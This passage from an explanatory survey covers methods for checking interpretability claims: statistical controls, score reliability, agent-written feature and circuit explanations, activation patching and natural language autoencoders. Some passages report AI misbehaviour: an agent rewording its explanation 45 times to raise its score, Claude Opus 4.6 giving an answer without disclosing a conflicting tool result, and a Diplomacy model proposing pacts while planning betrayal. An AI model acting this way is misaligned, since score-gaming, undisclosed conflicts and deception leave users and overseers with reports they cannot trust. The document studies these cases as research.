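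*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues for making such controls routine. It treats an explanation as an estimate from limited data, which therefore needs a margin of error and a test against a null model, a system built to lack the claimed mechanism. A null model with random weights shows whether training mattered at all, one with shuffled labels shows whether the analysis finds patterns in noise, and a partly trained one can show whether a pattern was already there early in training.

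Twenty null models are enough for a basic test. If the real model beats all of them, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 5%. The paper argues that this need not take much compute, which is true of methods that analyze a finished model. SAEs take more because every random network needs its own SAE. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one data-center GPU to train each SAE, so training twenty would take about ten days.

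Many of the fixes for false findings in interpretability so far, including random baselines, were statistical remedies that researchers introduced case by case. The paper makes this point in reply to the objection that better interpretability methods will remove false findings without statistics. It also concedes that beating a random network is "a low bar", since several incompatible explanations can fit the same measurements and could all beat one, as with the neuron that might signal a capital letter or count sentences. Researchers need new experiments, usually interventions, to tell such explanations apart.

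The proposal doesn't apply to exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses, or to studies of what people understand. It requires researchers to disclose their choice of task, but doesn't stop them from choosing one that favors their preferred explanation.

### How much scores change between runs

A score is useful only if a second run gives roughly the same result. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, with roughly 250 features per experiment. The researchers varied one choice at a time: the collection of texts, the random draw of ten activating texts, the model that writes the explanation, and the wording of the explanation. Besides the three scores above, they used purity, which measures whether a feature's strongest activations fall on texts that a judge considers examples of the concept.

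The table gives the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. By convention, a value below 0.5 is poor and one above 0.75 is good. Estimates can fall slightly below zero when there are no stable differences. Each cell shows Pythia-160M first and Apertus-8B second.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
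|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of texts | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Collection of texts | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Explainer model | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Drawing a different set of ten texts was enough to change how the features ranked. On every score except fuzzing, the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as two random lists would. This kind of instability didn't show up in the averages. For example, mean detection scores for Pythia-160M stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of texts. It didn't show up when comparing the explanations either, because they remained similar in meaning even when their scores changed a lot.

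These results cast doubt on papers that use such scores to claim that a new SAE design is better. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variance in scores, while the choice among three SAE designs accounted for less than 7%.

Some of the instability is probably sampling error. Each detection score came from about ten activating and ten non-activating texts. If the true accuracy is 67%, a score based on 20 texts has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, which could easily exceed the real differences between features. With 200 texts, the number Paulo and colleagues used, the standard error would be about 3 points. But larger tests can't remove all of the variation, because the explainer also wrote a new explanation for each draw.

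The differences between text collections are harder to interpret, since a feature may actually behave differently in code and in prose. But van der Ben and colleagues found instability even between two collections of general web text. They used one judge and studied one layer of each model, so other setups may be more or less stable.

The fuzzing results are hard to reconcile with those of Paulo and colleagues, who found that fuzzing agreed best with human ratings. Here, rewording an explanation without changing its meaning made fuzzing scores unreliable. The two studies used different judges and numbers of texts, which may explain the conflict, but for now it would be unwise to rely on fuzzing alone.

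### An agent, a pipeline and human experts

An investigator that can run experiments should write better explanations than a model that only reads examples. Parkhamchuk and Payne, working in the SPAR research program, tested this on Gemma 2 2B. They first reviewed Delphi's explanations of 50 features and judged that 19 (38%) failed. Only two of the 19 were factually wrong. Of the rest, seven were too broad or too narrow, seven described the input when the feature was mainly about the model's output, and three were unclear.

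They then built an agent on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, with tools to address these failures. The agent could sample weak activations, write texts intended to refute its own hypothesis, amplify a feature while the model being studied was writing, and score its own drafts. Each feature cost $0.39 to $1.70 to explain. Human experts explained the same features using Neuronpedia, a website for exploring SAE features, where they could also test prompts and amplify features. The table shows average scores on 27 features. The embedding score uses a small model to measure whether an explanation is closer in meaning to activating texts than to other texts.

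| Explanations by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The agent roughly matched Delphi, and the experts scored lower than both. (The summary of the study compares 58% for the experts with 82% and 84% for the others, but the 58% is a detection score and the other two are averages.)

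The experts may have written worse explanations, or the judge may have failed to use good ones. For at least one feature, the judge almost certainly misapplied the experts' explanation. Delphi's explanation was the phrase "so far", and it scored 97.5% on detection. The experts wrote that the feature is active on "so" or "thus" in "so far" or "thus far", and on "to" in "to date", and their explanation scored 59%. Every text that fits Delphi's version also fits the experts' version, so a judge that applied both correctly would have found at least as many activating texts with the longer one. The longer version could lose points only on inactive texts that contain "thus far" or "to date", and random text rarely contains either.

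The embedding scores support the same conclusion. They don't require a judge model to apply the explanation, and the experts trail by less than 2 points on them. This support is weak, though, because Paulo and colleagues found that embedding scores agree poorly with human ratings (0.32).

The agent's behavior also shows the risk of optimizing for the score. In one run, it tested four theories and then made 45 attempts to reword its explanation, seeking a 2% gain. It rarely amplified features, which Parkhamchuk and Payne say is because doing so didn't improve its scores. A simple script that tried several styles of explanation and kept the highest-scoring one beat both the agent and Delphi.

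Parkhamchuk and Payne see the results as weak evidence of a ceiling on scores, caused by SAE features that have no clean description. A ceiling could explain why the agent and Delphi scored about the same, but not why the experts did worse. Still, the study doesn't establish that the experts' explanations were more accurate overall, because the experts wrote them to meet the study's own criteria and 27 features is a small sample. A fairer test would have independent people apply all three sets of explanations to the same unseen texts.

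### When experts like a hypothesis that doesn't help

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that expert ratings of explanations can mislead, as automated judges can. They trained a language model to play Diplomacy, a seven-player strategy game based on negotiation, and looked for how its behavior changed during training. Language models summarized the game transcripts in stages and proposed 14 hypotheses. Other hypotheses came from SAE features whose activity rose or fell over training, taken singly or in groups with a common theme.

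Three experts judged whether each hypothesis was clear enough to apply and worth exploring, without knowing where it came from. The hypotheses written from summaries were rated highest, with 90% of judgments favorable on helpfulness and 86% on clarity. The researchers then gave judge models two excerpts, one from early in training and one from late, and asked which was which. A hypothesis passed if reading it made the models significantly more accurate. Only 3 of the 14 hypotheses from summaries passed, compared with 9 of 20 from single features and 26 of 29 from groups of features.

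The result of 3 out of 14 may be too harsh. One hypothesis was that the model proposes pacts while secretly planning to attack its partners, which is hard to recognize in a 250-token excerpt.

The 26 out of 29, in contrast, is probably too high. For each pair, the researchers picked one excerpt that showed the behavior, from the stage where the hypothesis predicted it would be more common, and drew the other at random. A judge could therefore answer correctly just by spotting the behavior, even if it was equally common at both stages. When the researchers drew both excerpts at random, accuracy rose by an average of 8.3 points for hypotheses from summaries and 7.0 for those from features, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain.

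People also had mixed results with the hypotheses. In a study with 32 volunteers, a hypothesis about dividing the map into spheres of influence raised accuracy by 52 points, while one about switching to foreign languages lowered it by 28. Several of the excerpts for the foreign-language hypothesis contained no foreign language. Only one hypothesis written from summaries helped the volunteers. Favorable expert ratings were therefore a poor predictor of whether a hypothesis would help someone tell early play from late play.

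### A procedure for checking an explanation

The explanation has to be final before the test begins. If someone picked it from several candidates because it scored best, that score doesn't count as a test, because of the multiple testing problem described earlier.

1. Collect texts that nobody used to write or revise the explanation. A reasonable set is 100 activating texts, with ten from each tenth of the activation range, and 100 random non-activating ones. Report sensitivity and the false-positive rate separately, because an accuracy of 74% doesn't show which of them is poor.

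2. Add near misses. Have a language model write texts with the same words but a different meaning ("so far away") and texts with the same meaning but different words ("up to now"). Then run the model under study to find out which of them activate the feature, and report these results separately from those on random texts.

3. Run controls. Score explanations of unrelated features on the same texts to see how well a wrong explanation does. If the claim is that the model learned a concept, repeat the whole pipeline on a copy with random weights, including the training of the SAE.

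4. Repeat the process with at least five new draws of texts and a second explainer model. For a set of features, van der Ben and colleagues suggest an intraclass correlation of at least 0.5, and an overlap between lists of top features of at least twice what chance would produce. For a single feature, report the range of scores.

5. Read the judge's answers when a score is surprisingly low or high. Having a person apply the explanation to 20 of the texts can show whether the explanation or the judge is at fault.

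6. If the explanation says that the feature causes something, change the feature's activity and measure what the model does. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of the features they examined are mainly about the model's output. Detection can't confirm a causal claim about any of them, because a feature may be active whenever a certain kind of word is likely to come next without making the model write it.

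## Checking explanations of circuits by intervening in the model

An explanation of a circuit is a claim that certain components cause a certain behavior. The way to test it is to change a component and see whether the model's output changes as predicted. The standard method is activation patching, which replaces part of a model's activity on one text with its activity on another.

### Patching one sentence

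GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced this behavior to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Together these heads find the names, discount the one that appears twice and copy the one that remains. Suppose a report claims that head 9.9 (head 9 in layer 9) does the copying. A patching test would go like this:

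1. Run the model on the sentence and record its scores for "Mary" and "John" as the next word. These scores are called logits, and a higher one means a higher probability. On sentences like this, the right name leads by 3.56 on average.
2. Run the model on a sentence with the same grammar and three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". Save the output of head 9.9 at the last word.
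3. Run the original sentence again, but overwrite the head's output at the last word with the saved one. Let the later layers compute as usual.
4. Measure Mary's lead again. If it has shrunk, the original output of head 9.9 was helping the model choose "Mary".
5. Repeat this with many sentences, and with other heads for comparison.

Wang and colleagues used a narrower version, path patching, which changes only what a head sends directly to the output. Three heads, including 9.9, caused a large drop when patched. This showed that the heads mattered but not that they copied names, so the researchers also computed what each head would write if it attended to a single name. For these three heads, that name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

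In activation patching, the choice of second sentence determines what the test can detect. Suppose the first sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. Using "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" as the second sentence changes the answer to John, but the answer is still the first name mentioned, so the patch tests for information about the name and not its position. Changing only the giver to Mary changes both the name and its position. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends trying several such variations, because a component that responds the same way to both sentences will appear to do nothing.

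The steps above test whether a component is necessary by spoiling it and checking whether the answer gets worse. The reverse test puts the head's output from the Mary sentence into the model's run on the Alice sentence. If the answer changes back to "Mary", that would show the output is sufficient. The two tests can give different results when more than one component is involved. If the model needs both A and B, spoiling either one breaks the answer, but restoring only one doesn't fix it. If either A or B is enough, restoring one fixes the answer, but spoiling only one has no effect. A component near the end of the model can also pass the sufficiency test just because its saved output already contains the results of earlier components.

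The measurement can also mislead. In a sufficiency test, the model usually starts out strongly favoring the wrong name, so a patch that merely damages the model brings the two names' scores closer together, which looks like partial recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking each name's score separately. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also found that changing the measure or the method of corrupting the input could change the conclusion.

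### What a positive result leaves open

A positive result shows that a component's output carries information that differs between the two sentences and affects the answer. The result applies to sentences like those tested. It doesn't show that the component has the role described in the report, or that no other component does the same job.

When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name-copying heads at once, the correct name's lead over the other name fell by only 5%, because other heads that normally do little of the copying took over. Judging by this test alone, the three heads would seem to hardly matter. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which such backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so disabling a component usually still has a visible, though weaker, effect.

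Redundancy can also make an incomplete circuit look complete. With all other heads replaced by their average output, the 26-head circuit kept 87% of the full model's lead, a gap of 0.46. A smaller circuit that lacked both the backup heads and the heads that push against the right answer had a gap of only 0.1. The researchers exposed the omission by disabling the same heads in the circuit and in the full model and comparing the results. The 26-head circuit also failed the hardest version of this test, in which a targeted search found sets of heads whose removal left the circuit and the full model up to 3.09 apart.

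*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) found that one automated tool for finding circuits returned substantially different circuits when only the order in which it visited the heads changed. Another tool gave results that depended on the names used in the sentences. A circuit that works may therefore not be the only one that a search could have found.

Patching can also put a model into a state that no real text would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found this with several common methods. For example, if a model's normal activations fill a disc, combining one coordinate from one normal point with the other coordinate from a second can give a point 41% farther from the center than the edge of the disc. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers. But it may switch on a pathway that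 is never active on real text, and if that pathway happens to produce the predicted answer, the test confirms a false explanation.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted such pathways in four language models so they would know which interventions had worked for the wrong reason (false successes). The obvious check, how far the patched activation lies from normal ones, was worse than chance at identifying false successes on a task of choosing "he" or "she". A better check restricts later neurons to the ranges they show on real text and measures how much of the effect remains. It separated false successes from genuine ones well (AUROC 0.82 to 1.00) when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal range, but when every neuron stayed within range, AUROC was only 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models.

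The danger seems greatest when an algorithm searches for an intervention that produces the desired answer. On the same task, 81% to 100% of the successful interventions found by one such search relied mainly on planted pathways that the better check could detect. Without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful interventions in GPT-2 and Pythia depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on one grammar task, but only when Liu and Chen barred the search from using the direction that carried the genuine signal. These figures may be too low, because the check often misses pathways whose neurons stay within their normal range.

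Finally, almost any disturbance might have had the same effect as the chosen one. *Prune to Probe* (2026) compares each intervention with random ones of matched size. It rejects any case where the random ones also change the output substantially, even if the chosen intervention changes it much more. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) requires the effect of patching to be larger than in two controls. The first control patches the same number of random heads from outside the circuit. The second patches the circuit's own heads, but with activations from a prompt that follows the same rule and contains different tokens.

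When an investigator fits a direction to data, the fitting procedure needs a control too. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) compares the fitted direction with a random direction that has the statistics of normal activations, and with a direction fitted the same way to shuffled labels. The paper treats the shuffled-label control as the stricter one because it shows whether the procedure would have produced the effect without any real signal.

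### Comparing an agent with published explanations

Haklay and colleagues tested whether an agent could reproduce human researchers' published explanations of six circuits. Two of the circuits complete the Mary-and-John sentence, one in GPT-2 small and one in Pythia-160M. The others choose a plausible end year for a war, complete an acronym, recall an object's color, and recall which object is in which box. The circuits had between 8 and 64 components. The agent received the list of components, so it only had to explain them, not find them.

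The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, could patch activations, see where heads attended, and convert a component's output into word predictions. It analyzed every component three times, making 6,382 tool calls in total. Claude then grouped components with similar functions, and GPT-5 matched each explanation to one of the published descriptions of that circuit. In a baseline, Claude received one fixed batch of results per component and wrote its explanation in a single step.

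Both systems came fairly close to the published explanations, though neither matched them consistently. The agent did about as well as the baseline, so its extra experiments didn't consistently improve agreement with experts. This may be partly due to the scoring. The war circuit has only two published descriptions, so random matching would be right half the time. For head 9.9, the agent tried other verbs, other name orders and companies in place of people, and concluded that the head responds only to human names. Matching that conclusion to the description "copies the remaining name" gives no credit for the extra detail and doesn't check whether it is correct.

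The published answers weren't always right either. An agent that accurately reported the inconsistent behavior of the "previous-token" head in Pythia-160M, described earlier, could have lost points for it. The box circuit has 40 "value fetcher" heads, whose published role is to find the right object and copy its name. Haklay and colleagues checked them on 500 examples. Only 12 heads gave the right object their strongest attention in more than half of the examples, and one did so in 2%. Some of these heads may help in another way, but the shared label describes many of them poorly.

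### When the agent already knows the answer

An agent's agreement with a published explanation is weak confirmation if the agent has read that explanation. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 about the GPT-2 name circuit, without tools or web access, it listed the heads by number and described their roles. It assigned at least 16 of the answer key's 18 heads to the right group. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit, but it got some roles wrong and credited the work to the wrong company.

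Nothing in the investigations made it obvious that Claude remembered the published answers. It didn't mention recognizing the task, most of its explanations avoided the published terms, and its scores were imperfect. Memory is also hard to tell apart from good guessing. Claude didn't recognize the box circuit, but from one example sentence it often described an algorithm much like the published one. If a published label is wrong, an agent that remembers it can repeat the mistake and appear to confirm it.

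To test whether the systems used their evidence, the researchers mixed the experimental results for the GPT-2 name circuit with shuffled versions of those results. Accuracy hardly changed until the shuffled share passed 70%, and then fell substantially, so memory alone can't explain the scores. The steady accuracy below 70% is ambiguous, because the right name may still stand out across prompts despite the noise. The test also can't show that the evidence would have been enough without memory, since an agent that knows the answer may need only a hint to choose it.

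### The swap test

Haklay and colleagues also propose a test that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. Each head has one set of weights that determines which tokens it attends to and another that determines what information it passes on from them. For every pair of heads, they swapped each set separately, measured the change in the model's next-word probabilities over 40 examples, and averaged the two results to get a distance between the heads.

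They then scored each grouping by its silhouette, which compares a head's average distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. Scores run from −1 to 1, and higher scores mean tighter, better separated groups. The table gives scores for the five tasks they tested this way, with the agent and baseline figures averaged over runs.

| Circuit | Experts | Agent | Single-step baseline | Random groups |
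|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 small | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 | −0.28 |
| Names, Pythia-160M | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 | −0.24 |
| Acronyms | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.18 |
| Colored objects | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.28 |
| Objects in boxes | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.24 |

On all five circuits, the agent beat random grouping and the experts did at least as well as the agent. But the experts' score of 0.02 for colored objects means either that the published groups are loose or that the test can't detect what their members have in common. Groupings with higher scores tended to agree better with the experts' groupings, but the rank correlation varied. It was 0.74 for the GPT-2 name circuit, which Claude had memorized, and 0.03 for the Pythia one.

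The researchers suggest using the score to choose among several runs. On acronyms, the agent's best grouping scored 0.30, well above the experts' score. Because that grouping was the best of 15, it should be tested on new examples before anyone relies on it.

The test checks only which heads belong together, so a correct group would score the same whether the agent labelled it "detects verbs" or "copies names". Two heads that do the same job could also fail the swap because each has adapted to the activations in its own layer, while two heads that do very little could pass because neither affects the output much. A grouping the agent remembered also scores as well as one it worked out from experiments.

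### Where agents fail when the answer is known

Khan and colleagues' benchmark uses 84 small transformers instead of published circuits. The transformers were trained to follow known programs, such as counting or sorting, so what each of 163 components does is known from the program. They left out the two name-completion tasks because an agent might remember the answers. Their agent observes a component, states a hypothesis, plans a test that could refute it and runs the code. The last two rows of the table show human ratings of 17 components.

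| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right category of role | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of component descriptions (0–1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Right description of the whole task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code ran without error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |
| Hypothesis fits the observations (0–2) | 1.94 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 1.41 |
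| Plan tests the hypothesis (0–2) | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

The category scores are less impressive than they look, because there are only five categories and 72 of the 163 components belong to one of them. Always choosing that category would score 44%. The descriptions are a harder test, and no model scored above 0.59 on them.

The stronger models failed mainly in planning and running their tests. A typical incomplete plan was to disable a head and check whether the running fraction of x tokens changed. That tests whether the head matters, but not the agent's more specific claim about which positions it reads. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran its code most reliably but wrote weaker plans than GPT-5.4 and Gemini. Common coding errors included mismatched array shapes, misused library functions and positions off by one because of the start-of-text marker. The plan ratings are the least reliable results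 in the table, because the two raters agreed only modestly (0.37, where 0 is chance).

An agent can explain a circuit correctly without testing its explanation. When Khan and colleagues removed the testing stage, the share of correct task descriptions fell by 14 percentage points for Gemini, 10 for Claude, 3 for GPT-5.4 and 1 for Qwen, so an untested first guess was often correct. They also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, without requiring it to follow a set sequence of steps. It described the task correctly as often as the agent that followed the steps using the same model (77%), but it intervened in the network in only 15 cases. In 12 others it only observed the network, and in four it inferred the task from the examples without loading the network.

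The researchers then had three models describe the ten components of a circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. Human raters judged eight of Claude's descriptions correct, six of GPT-5.4's and one of Gemini's. Gemini, which had the best descriptions on the benchmark, often treated a signal that pointed towards the answer as a cause of it. That is a mistake because such a signal may have little effect on the answer. Removing one late layer's output, which pointed strongly towards the right answer, lowered accuracy only from 100% to 99%. Ten components are too few to rank the models, but the results suggest that a good benchmark score may not carry over to an ordinary model.

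Claude first proposed that head 16.1 in the same circuit was a main carrier of the third number, but removing the head had no effect. Claude then proposed that the head was a backup and removed it together with two stronger heads. In the researchers' own tests, accuracy was 41% without the two stronger heads and 12% without all three. If Claude had stopped after its first experiment, it might have reported that the head did nothing.

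### A protocol for confirming a circuit explanation

The test should use a task that the investigator can't answer from memory. Evaluators can check this by asking the underlying model to describe the circuit before they give it any tools, and by asking the judge model to do the same. If the circuit is published, they can shuffle the numbering of the heads within each layer, moving their weights with them. The network behaves exactly as before, but a remembered list of head numbers is now wrong. The agent may still remember which roles to expect, so an unpublished circuit, or a network trained on a new program, is a stronger test.

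The next step is to fix the predictions, including the sentences, the measure and the smallest effect that would count, and then test them on fresh runs. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) warns that ordinary estimates can mislead when a search scans many components and revises its hypotheses as it runs. The predictions should cover inputs for which the explanation and a simpler account predict different results. If GPT-2 finds the answer by discounting the repeated name, then repeating both names should make it choose the wrong one more often. When Wang and colleagues added "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses, the model preferred the wrong name in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. With an extra sentence about John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length wasn't the cause.

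It helps to run matched random interventions alongside the real one. For the three name-copying heads, these could be 20 random sets of three heads from outside the circuit, patched at the same position with activations from the same sentences. If the real set has a larger effect than all 20, the p-value is 1/21, calculated in the same way as for the random networks in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. It also helps to set a limit in advance on how much the random sets may change the output, because a model that reacts strongly to any disturbance is a poor test of a specific claim.

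Researchers should test necessity and sufficiency separately and report both results. If spoiling a component has no effect, they should spoil it together with its likely backups before concluding that it is irrelevant. If restoring a component brings the answer back, they should check whether it computes the answer or only passes on the result of earlier layers. To claim that the circuit is complete, they need to make the comparison that Wang and colleagues made, disabling the same parts in the circuit and in the full model. Showing that certain heads contribute to the answer takes much less evidence than showing how the model finds the answer, and the report should claim only what the tests support.

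Khan and colleagues recommend keeping every failed experiment in the record, including code that crashed and hypotheses that the agent dropped. Their agent gets three hypotheses per component and five attempts to run its code at each stage. If no hypothesis survives, the agent keeps the last one as a tentative explanation, which can read just like a confirmed one. For each component, the report should therefore state whether a causal test ran, what the predicted result was and whether the prediction held. A component whose test never ran should count as unexplained, even if its description is plausible.

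## Checking explanations of why a model behaved as it did

Auditors often need to explain one odd thing a model did, such as answering an English message in Russian. Tracing a circuit for every case would take too long, so some use tools that put the model's activations into words. These descriptions can be wrong, even though they read like an account of what the model was thinking. The most direct test is usually to change the prompt and see whether the behavior goes away.

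### Two tools that put activations into words

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a general-purpose version that starts as a copy of the model under study. Researchers insert activations into the copy's input as if they were words, ask questions whose answers they already know, and train the copy to answer correctly. An auditor can then ask about things nobody can check directly, such as whether the model's activations represented its situation as a test.

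The wording of a question can suggest the answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained several oracles and found that simply rewording the questions shifted the oracles' scores by up to 10%. When they asked one oracle about a model's answer on bypassing electronic locks, it fabricated an unrelated theory about memorable brand names.

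An oracle can also answer from its own general knowledge. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports that an oracle answered more readily when it received no activations. The oracle barely beat chance (AUROC 0.55) at predicting whether the model under study was about to answer A or B. *Do Natural Language Interpretability Methods Convey Privileged Information?* found that tools of this kind can pass existing benchmarks without any access to the model's internals. Better training has so far made oracles easier to use, but Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) call the gains in capability marginal in *Building Better Activation Oracles*.

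A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without being asked a question about it. It consists of two language models. The verbalizer describes the activation in a few short paragraphs, and the reconstructor estimates the activation from that description alone. The two are trained to bring the estimate close to the original. The estimate is usually scored by the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always outputs the average activation and 1 if it reproduces each activation exactly. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

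Before this training, both models learn from examples in which Claude reads a text and guesses what a language model would be thinking at that point. Without these examples, the verbalizer wrote nonsense.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that an unprompted description is better evidence than an oracle's answer. If an NLA's description mentions Russian, no question about Russian prompted it. That removes one source of error, but the description can still be false.

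### Why a good reconstruction can contain false statements

NLA training compares the rebuilt activation with the original, but doesn't check the description against the text or the model's behavior. If the verbalizer described every text about cats as a text about dogs, and vice versa, and the reconstructor learned to undo the swap, the rebuilt activations would be just as accurate as with correct descriptions.

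In practice, the starting examples and a penalty for drifting from them keep the descriptions close to ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information is in the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

But a false detail can carry useful information too. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) give the example of a text stating that the singer Jonn Hart's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's description gave his full name as Kristopher Ellis and then as Tracy Ellzell. Both names are wrong, but either helps the reconstructor by indicating that the text is revealing someone's real name. Šekrst and Geld (2026) write in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify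 Without Explaining* that a description can be good enough to identify an activation and still explain it wrongly.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) measured this difference by using the reconstructor to judge which description fitted an activation better. The activation's own description fitted better than descriptions from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It fitted better than a copy with one claim made false only 60.2% of the time. With 35 comparisons, the standard error is 6.7 points, so the result is compatible with guessing, which would score 50%. The test also assumed that the NLA's original description was true. Some of the altered claims may have been false before they were altered, which would make the original harder to pick out.

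A replication on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, shows that an NLA can reconstruct well even when few of its claims are true. The researchers trained one NLA normally and another from starting examples that Claude had filled with false statements. The normal NLA's reconstructions explained 70% of the variance, and the other's explained 68%. A judge model rated 7.6% of the normal NLA's claims as true of the text, compared with 0.7% for the one trained from false examples. Lek and colleagues cite the same result as evidence that NLAs with similar reconstruction can differ greatly in accuracy.

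Claude's false examples usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may explain much of the result. An NLA trained using only the final paragraph of each example, which describes the last word, still explained 67% of the variance.

Training does remove some false content. In another run, every starting example ended with the statement that Carthage must be destroyed. The NLA stopped including this sentence in its descriptions within 100 training steps, presumably because it took up space and was the same for every activation. Training therefore tends to remove useless statements, but false ones that vary with the text can remain. The experiments used one small model and a fifth of the usual number of documents, so larger NLAs may depend less on their starting examples.

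### How often the statements are true

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text and had a smaller Claude model check each claim against the text. Claims about themes held up more often than claims about names or details. The paper shows the rates only in a chart, but the Qwen replication gives them as 64% for themes, 28% for named entities and 24% for details. Most of the false claims were related to the text. For example, the NLA named a specific chronicle for a passage about Korean historical records that didn't mention it.

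Repetition is a useful sign that a claim is true. The researchers generated descriptions at the last ten tokens of each text and found that a claim was more likely to be true if it had also appeared at earlier tokens. Invented details tend to change from one token to the next. Repetition isn't independent confirmation, though, because the same verbalizer wrote all ten descriptions and could make the same mistake each time. Deleting a claim and measuring how much worse the reconstruction gets is a less reliable test. Deleting true claims made it worse by more on average, but the differences were too noisy to judge single claims.

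Lek and colleagues got worse results from four other NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. The input text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the NLAs' claims. Some of these claims may still be true, because the text can't confirm a correct statement about what the model expects to come next. A judge model using the same descriptions picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time, so the descriptions were informative overall despite many wrong details.

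The two groups disagree about the effect of training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same on Claude models. Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. They report correlations of 0.78 to 0.96, but their index also counts writing defects, so these figures don't measure false claims alone. Neither result supports expecting fewer false statements when the reconstruction score improves.

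In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a judge to NLA training that rewarded claims it could verify and penalized ones it could refute. Using the judge for the last 50 training steps made checkable claims substantially more accurate, but using it throughout training made the descriptions vague. One description that had named a Korean language club at a particular university became an "academic event or presentation announcement". Vague claims are harder to refute, so anyone comparing NLAs by accuracy should also compare how specific their descriptions are.

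All these rates are for claims about text that a judge can read. Nobody has a comparable rate for claims about the model's private reasoning, such as a claim that the model suspected it was being tested. Since most specific claims about readable text are wrong, a specific claim about private reasoning needs other evidence.

### The Russian reply and the ignored tool result

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues provided such evidence for several findings from their audit of Opus 4.6. An early version of the model sometimes switched languages without reason, and in one case it answered a distressed user's English message in Russian. The message mentioned vodka, but the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

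They then examined five transcripts in which the model had switched to five different languages. The NLA's output referred to the eventual language well before the switch, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero. This rules out that the NLA simply mentions foreign languages often. The researchers suspected that the training data contained prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples.

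The training data is good evidence because it doesn't depend on the NLA. A stronger test would be to retrain the model without those examples and see whether the switching stops.

In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. According to the NLA's descriptions, the model had worked out 491 before using the tool. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributed to an answer. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the question, and they contributed more to the answer than a feature for numbers ending in 92 that was active on the tool's output.

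That supports the account of where 491 came from. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had noticed the mismatch and hadn't planned to deceive anyone. The attribution graph doesn't test that interpretation, so the claim about deception has much weaker support than the claim about arithmetic.

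### Unspoken awareness of being tested

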